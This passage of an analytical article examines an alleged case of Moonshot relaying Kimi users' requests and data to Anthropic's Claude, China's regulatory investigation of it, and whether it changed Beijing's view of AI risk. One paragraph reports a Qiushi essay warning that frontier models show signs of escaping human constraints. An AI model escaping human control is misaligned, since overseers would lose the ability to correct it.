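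林 also explains why the allegation is awkward for Beijing, which presents its AI industry as self-reliant. If Claude was answering Kimi's customers, Moonshot depended on an American model for part of its daily service as well as for training. The larger the share of requests Moonshot relayed, the more this undermines Beijing's claim.

### China's investigation of the leak

China's clearest response to the alleged leak has been a regulatory investigation, which The Information reported on 22 September. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China visited the offices of Moonshot and DeepSeek to find out how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik's summary of Western reports. They were also concerned that the companies had broken Chinese data security rules. Stan writes that neither company has commented publicly.

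The Cyberspace Administration has considerable power over both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Stan notes that it polices data leaving China and can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court. It does not seem to have used that power on Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro after Bessent's interview. By early December there was no known penalty against either company over the data. The regulator may still be investigating, may have settled the matter privately, or may have found less than Anthropic alleged.

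Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies started their own audits. This suggests the allegation had practical effects beyond the two companies under investigation. But a cautious company would check its systems after the regulator summoned seven of its competitors, even if it doubted Anthropic's account, so we can't infer from the audits whether the leak happened.

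China is also not known to have issued any new rule on sending data abroad that cites the case. But if Moonshot secretly sent surveillance footage and working passwords to an American company, the authorities could probably act under existing law. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that sends personal information abroad must generally tell the people concerned who will receive it and get their separate consent. The Data Security Law of the same year restricts exports of "important data".

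### Did the incident change Beijing's view of AI?

The investigation is good evidence that Chinese officials took the alleged leak seriously, but much weaker evidence for Bessent's claim that the leak showed them how powerful AI is. The regulator reportedly asked how much data had leaked and whether the companies had broken the rules. Officials would have asked the same questions about an ordinary translation service that forwarded documents to the United States.

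The dates also cast doubt on Bessent's explanation. By 張's account, Bessent said China woke up over a period of 60 days. More than half of that period had passed when Anthropic published its report. The leak could have contributed to a change of mind after the report, but it can't explain an earlier one unless Chinese officials had learned of the leak privately.

Chinese officials had already shown that they were willing to discuss AI. In the July statement, the Commerce Ministry asked the United States to strengthen "dialogue and communication on AI". On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, the ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. It added that the industry was at a critical stage, with new risks emerging that both countries should deal with responsibly. In November 2023, China had joined the United States and other countries in signing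 the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

Several Chinese warnings and plans from the autumn of 2026 do show that AI risk was getting official attention:

- **September:** China's spy chief gave the warning about "cognitive" warfare that Brown reported.
- **3 November:** China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).
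- **Later reported in November:** *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

These accounts do not link any of the three to Kimi. The spy chief was worried about hostile information campaigns, which can happen without a leak from a Chinese chatbot. The November plan might eventually address what Moonshot allegedly did, because safety standards for the whole life of an AI system could include rules on where a service sends its users' requests. But the planning agency could have wanted such standards for many other reasons.

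Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay supports Bessent's broader point that people close to the Chinese leadership were taking the dangers of AI seriously. But it is about models escaping human control, which Anthropic does not allege in Moonshot's case. K3's release, or the rapid progress of AI generally, would more naturally explain that worry.

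Bessent may still have heard something that isn't public. The leak could well have come up at Bessent's September meeting with Vice Premier He in New York, just before news of the investigation came out. But one conversation would show only that the leak had alarmed a senior official. To show that it had changed Beijing's view of AI, Bessent would need evidence that Chinese officials believed or did something different because of it.
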